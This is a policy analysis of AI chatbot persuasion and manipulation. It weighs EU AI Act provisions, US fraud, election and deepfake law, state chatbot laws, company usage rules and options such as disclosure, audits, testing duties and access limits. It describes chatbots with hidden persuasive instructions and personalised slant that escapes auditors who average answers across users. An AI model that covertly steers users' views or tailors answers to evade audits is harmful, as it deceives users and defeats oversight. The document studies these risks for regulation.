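Velez and colleagues note that a company that slanted its chatbot on many subjects would be easier to catch. Personalisation would make the slant harder to detect. Their chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so an auditor who averaged its answers to supporters and opponents might see no slant. To detect this, auditors would need accounts with realistic histories and known opinions, and would have to check whether the chatbot's position depended on the user's.

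Even a clear change in the answers might have an innocent cause, because companies often update their models and an update can alter many answers. Salvi and colleagues observe that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. An auditor who could read the chatbot's instructions would have found the basic income campaign immediately, but a slant from training might not appear there.

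### Conversations that nobody else sees

Most of these defences need someone other than the target to see the message. *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026) makes this point about medical advice. People argue publicly about vaccines and fluoride, so someone is likely to challenge a false claim about either. When someone privately asks a chatbot whether magnesium will help them sleep, nobody else sees the reply or challenges it.

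The same is true of political advice and fraud. A rival campaign can't answer an argument it doesn't know about, and volunteers can't write a note on a conversation they can't read. Auditors can test how a chatbot answers them, but they can't see what it told a particular person last month.

Warnings and literacy lessons don't have this problem, because people can remember them during a private conversation. But in the political experiments at least half of the persuasive effect remained, and warnings did less against slanted advice and sales talk. The company that runs a chatbot can often read the conversations and could step in, but that doesn't help if the company itself is doing the persuading, or if someone else is running the model from stolen or openly published weights.

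Users could also show their conversations to a friend, a journalist or a researcher, but they would first have to suspect something. In the book experiment, only 15% of people who talked to the chatbot that hid its aim reported any bias.

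## Would new restrictions add protection?

People can't report manipulation they haven't noticed, so lawmakers may need to put duties on those who build and run chatbots. The European Union already bans the most harmful manipulation and requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk. American law punishes fraud but leaves most political persuasion unregulated, partly because the Constitution protects it. Neither system protects people much from a company that quietly slants its own chatbot on a political question, so new rules could add the most protection there.

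### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. It covers manipulation only if four conditions hold at once, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
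3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or do distort it, by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to steal someone's savings would meet all four conditions of the ban. The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it also covers a system that learned to manipulate during training. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

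A company that secretly promoted a basic income, as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week experiment, would probably not break this rule. The hidden instruction looks like a manipulative technique, since under the guidelines lawful persuasion should be open about the system's objectives. But the harms listed there are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic, with harm to society as a possible addition. A voter who now favours a different policy has not obviously suffered any of them. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

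In other respects the ban is broader than it first appears. The guidelines take EU consumer law as a model, and under that law even accurate information can be misleading if the way a company presents it distorts people's decisions. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that sells a risky investment using only accurate but one-sided information. It can also cover slow harm, since the guidelines recognise that psychological harm may build up over time before anyone notices it.

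A related ban forbids exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, although the main ban could still cover an app that manipulates lonely users.

*Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the law differently. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, which added two bans that apply from 2 December. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, these bans cover sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, and do not affect persuasion.

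### What Europeans must be told

Article 50 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains its requirements. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Organisations and professionals who use AI must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if someone is legally responsible for publishing it and either a qualified person has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised real control over it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

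These duties leave out the kind of disclosure that worked best in experiments. Telling people that a chatbot was an AI did not make it less persuasive, but showing them its instructions halved its effect. A campaign's chatbot could comply with Article 50 by introducing itself as an AI and then argue for a candidate without revealing that it had been told to. The rule on text applies only to published text, not to private conversations. People who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons are exempt.

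Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, expects the new duties to improve transparency and accountability but not to deal with foreign interference or political division on their own. The experiments suggest that the duties would help even less with chatbots. They should help most against fake recordings.

### The European code for advanced models

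The AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect society on a large scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Every developer that signs its safety chapter must consider four risks, even if its own safety framework leaves them out: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

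The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at the public on a large scale or at individuals whose decisions have serious consequences. The definition includes open persuasion as well as deception. It also covers manipulation of a single important official, which measures of public opinion would miss. Under the code, speed is one of the features that can make a risk worse, but a risk doesn't have to be fast to qualify.

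Signatories must test a model for manipulation before release, trying at least as hard to draw out this ability as people likely to misuse it would. For persuasion, this might mean trying several sets of instructions and training the model further. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The developer must give them enough access, including to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

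The main weakness is that each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Developers have to justify their criteria, but neither the code nor OpenAI sets a numerical limit on how persuasive a model can be. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Usercentrics' *EU AI Act*, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. Regulators have therefore been able to penalise weak assessments for only four months. The code also doesn't cover small models, even those trained to be highly persuasive.

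### American law on fraud and elections

American fraud law applies whether a person or a model writes the lies. Federal law makes it a crime to use electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls cover AI-generated voices, so callers generally need a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with such a voice.

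Election law covers much less. Foreigners may not spend money to influence American elections, and advertisers have to say who paid for many kinds of political advertisement. It is illegal to pose fraudulently as a candidate's campaign. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write special rules for AI and said this ban applies whatever the technology. None of these laws stops a campaign from using a chatbot to argue for its candidate, or a company from giving its chatbot a political slant. Regulators might call it deceptive to advertise a slanted chatbot as neutral, but companies don't have to promise neutrality.

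More than two dozen states have passed laws on election deepfakes, and federal judges have struck down several of the strictest. California's AB 2839 banned "materially deceptive" audio and video about elections. It also let anyone who saw such material sue, according to Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025). A federal judge found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, and permanently barred the state from enforcing it against the challengers. As AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* explains, the court accepted that AI raised a new question but saw no reason to depart from long-standing free-speech principles.

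The Washington Times (2026) reports that another federal judge struck down a similar law in Hawaii in January 2026. The law had banned deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people voted. The judge found that it restricted protected political speech.

A second California law, AB 2655, failed for a different reason. It required social media companies to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. In August 2025 the judge who heard the AB 2839 case ruled that this requirement conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Congress could amend Section 230, but it cannot override the First Amendment by passing a law.

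The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that some courts might treat deepfakes differently, but the judges in California and Hawaii did not. If a state can't ban a fake video of a candidate, it would find it even harder to ban a chatbot that persuades voters with true but one-sided claims.

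Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's own words count as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A chatbot's output is probably easier to defend as speech when it follows a campaign's instructions than when nobody told it to take a side, because the campaign's message was chosen by a person.

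### What state laws on chatbots and advanced AI cover

California and New York also regulate chatbots and the companies that develop advanced models.

| Law | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot-disclosure law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote |
| New York's companion chatbot law | November 2025 | Remind users that they are talking to an AI, and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
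| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | January 2026 | Similar duties, with extra protection for children |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar duties for large developers |

The bot-disclosure law has the same gap as Article 50, because a chatbot can disclose that it is an AI without disclosing which side it favours. The companion laws address some of the most urgent harm to individuals, but not a chatbot that gradually changes a user's politics or recommends its owner's products.

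California's frontier law barely covers persuasion. It addresses catastrophic risks, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes its developer's or user's control, or a model that carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. Those crimes include theft by deception, so a model that ran scams by itself could qualify, but the losses would have to be 40 times those in the Arup fraud and count as one incident. Swaying an election would not qualify. New York's law covers similar catastrophes.

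OpenAI's newer framework goes further than California requires by including election interference, because OpenAI also wrote it to meet the European code. European rules may therefore affect how American companies test models they release worldwide.

### Company rules

AI companies can forbid uses that a government could not, because the First Amendment limits the government, not private businesses. OpenAI's usage policies ban political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban but narrowed it in September 2025. It now allows more ordinary political work but forbids deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters.

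OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do not reliably enforce the companies' bans. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models from both companies almost always argued for the political position they were given. The bans therefore depend on staff finding and closing accounts, which works better against a large influence operation than against one campaign worker asking for help with a speech.

Open models are harder to control. Meta's licence for Llama forbids using the model for fraud or disinformation, but Meta can't see what someone does with a copy on their own computer. The small Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues made more persuasive came with such terms. Meta has grounds to sue a business that openly breaks them, but an anonymous propagandist has little reason to care. Usage rules also don't bind the company that writes them, since it can change them or exempt itself.

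### The case for relying on existing law

Supporters of the present law can point out that it already punishes the clearest harms. Fraud is a crime everywhere, and a new law about AI would not make a scammer in another country easier to arrest. The political effects seen so far are also small. The hidden campaign for a basic income barely changed opinions, and hardly any voters replied to one election campaign's chatbot.

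New restrictions could also do harm. Officials would have to decide which arguments are manipulative, and a government could use that power against its critics. Even the European Commission accepts in its guidelines that lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions, so it is hard to say when a frightening campaign message becomes manipulative. Persuasive chatbots also have good uses. They can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and AEI suggests that they could help campaigns that can't afford a large staff to compete with richer ones.

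This position guards against governments controlling political argument, and it places no new burden on speech. Police and regulators already have the powers they need to enforce fraud law. But they usually depend on victims to complain, and people who don't know that a chatbot has misled them won't do so. Existing law also allows companies to slant their chatbots in most cases. The position is therefore strong on fraud and open campaigning, where new bans would add little, but weak on hidden persuasion.

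### The case for disclosure and audits

Disclosure rules could address hidden persuasion without banning anyone's opinions. A useful rule would go beyond Article 50 and require a chatbot's operator to reveal any instruction to promote a candidate, policy or product. The largest companies could also publish their instructions to chatbots, as xAI promised to do after the Grok episode, and let independent auditors test the chatbots' answers.

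This rule would restrict speech fairly little, since a campaign could still make any argument it liked. American courts have accepted comparable rules. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down limits on companies' political spending but upheld the requirement that political advertisements say who paid for them. Requiring companies to label their chatbots as biased would be riskier than requiring the instructions to be published, which lets readers judge for themselves. Bias is a matter of opinion, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment showed that accusations of bias can stop people from accepting accurate information.

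Regulators could enforce such a rule against the few companies whose chatbots most people use. Many employees would know about a deliberate slant, so a whistleblower might expose a company that hid one. The rule would do little about criminals, who would ignore it, or about a slant that comes from training and doesn't appear in the instructions. Audits are meant to catch slants that come from training, but nobody has yet shown that they work well when a chatbot adapts to each user.

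Even so, this kind of disclosure would fill the clearest gap in current law and impose only a modest burden. It probably offers more protection relative to its burden than any other option.

### The case for duties to test and reduce the risk

Disclosure doesn't help if a developer unknowingly releases a much more persuasive model. A duty to test would address this and stop a company from dropping persuasion from its list of risks when testing becomes inconvenient. The European code shows that such a duty can include outside evaluators and cover manipulation even when a company's own framework doesn't.

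Testing costs little compared with training a leading model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model moves opinion 3 points further than the last one, a developer would need about 1,570 people to talk to each model, assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap of roughly that size between two versions of GPT-4o. Paying all 3,140 people £12 an hour for half an hour each would cost about £19,000.

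It is harder to require developers to reduce the risk than to measure it, because training a model to be less persuasive in general would also make it less useful. A model that refused all political requests would hurt small campaigns that can't hire writers. A requirement focused on deception would have fewer of these drawbacks. The conspiracy experiments with GPT-5.2 suggest that a developer can block some dishonest uses without blocking ordinary debate.

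In the United States, a duty to run tests and publish the results would be easier to defend in court than a limit on how much a chatbot may influence voters. Regulators can check whether a large company has run the tests, but not yet whether its model is safe enough, because nobody knows what result would indicate severe harm. For now, a testing duty would mainly give early warning of a sudden jump in persuasiveness. That warning is worth the burden of testing, but it would protect people only if the developer or a regulator acted on it.

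### The case for limiting access

The other measures assume that someone responsible still controls the model. Once a model's weights are published or stolen, nobody can recall them, close a user's account or make the user disclose anything. Limits on access are the only option meant to prevent this loss of control. They could include stronger security, checks on customers' identity, and a delay before publishing the weights of an unusually persuasive model.

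The most persuasive systems are mostly general assistants that people also use for work and study. Restricting them to stop a few people from misusing them would deprive millions of a useful tool. Governments and large companies would still have these systems, and they may be the most dangerous persuaders because they already have an audience. For example, the owner of a popular chatbot would keep the access that a small party or charity would lose.

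Limits would also be hard to enforce. Regulators often identify powerful models by how much computation was used to train them, but the small Llama model became highly persuasive without much computation. People can already download models like it, and a new law would not remove copies already downloaded.

A narrower version is more practical. A government or developer could restrict systems built specifically to change minds, and the data needed to build them, without restricting general models. The UK AI Security Institute already does something like this by withholding transcripts that show how far each person's opinion moved. Few legitimate users need such data, so restricting it would do little harm to ordinary speech. This might slow down a small group of propagandists or fraudsters, but a company with millions of users could collect the same information from its own conversations.
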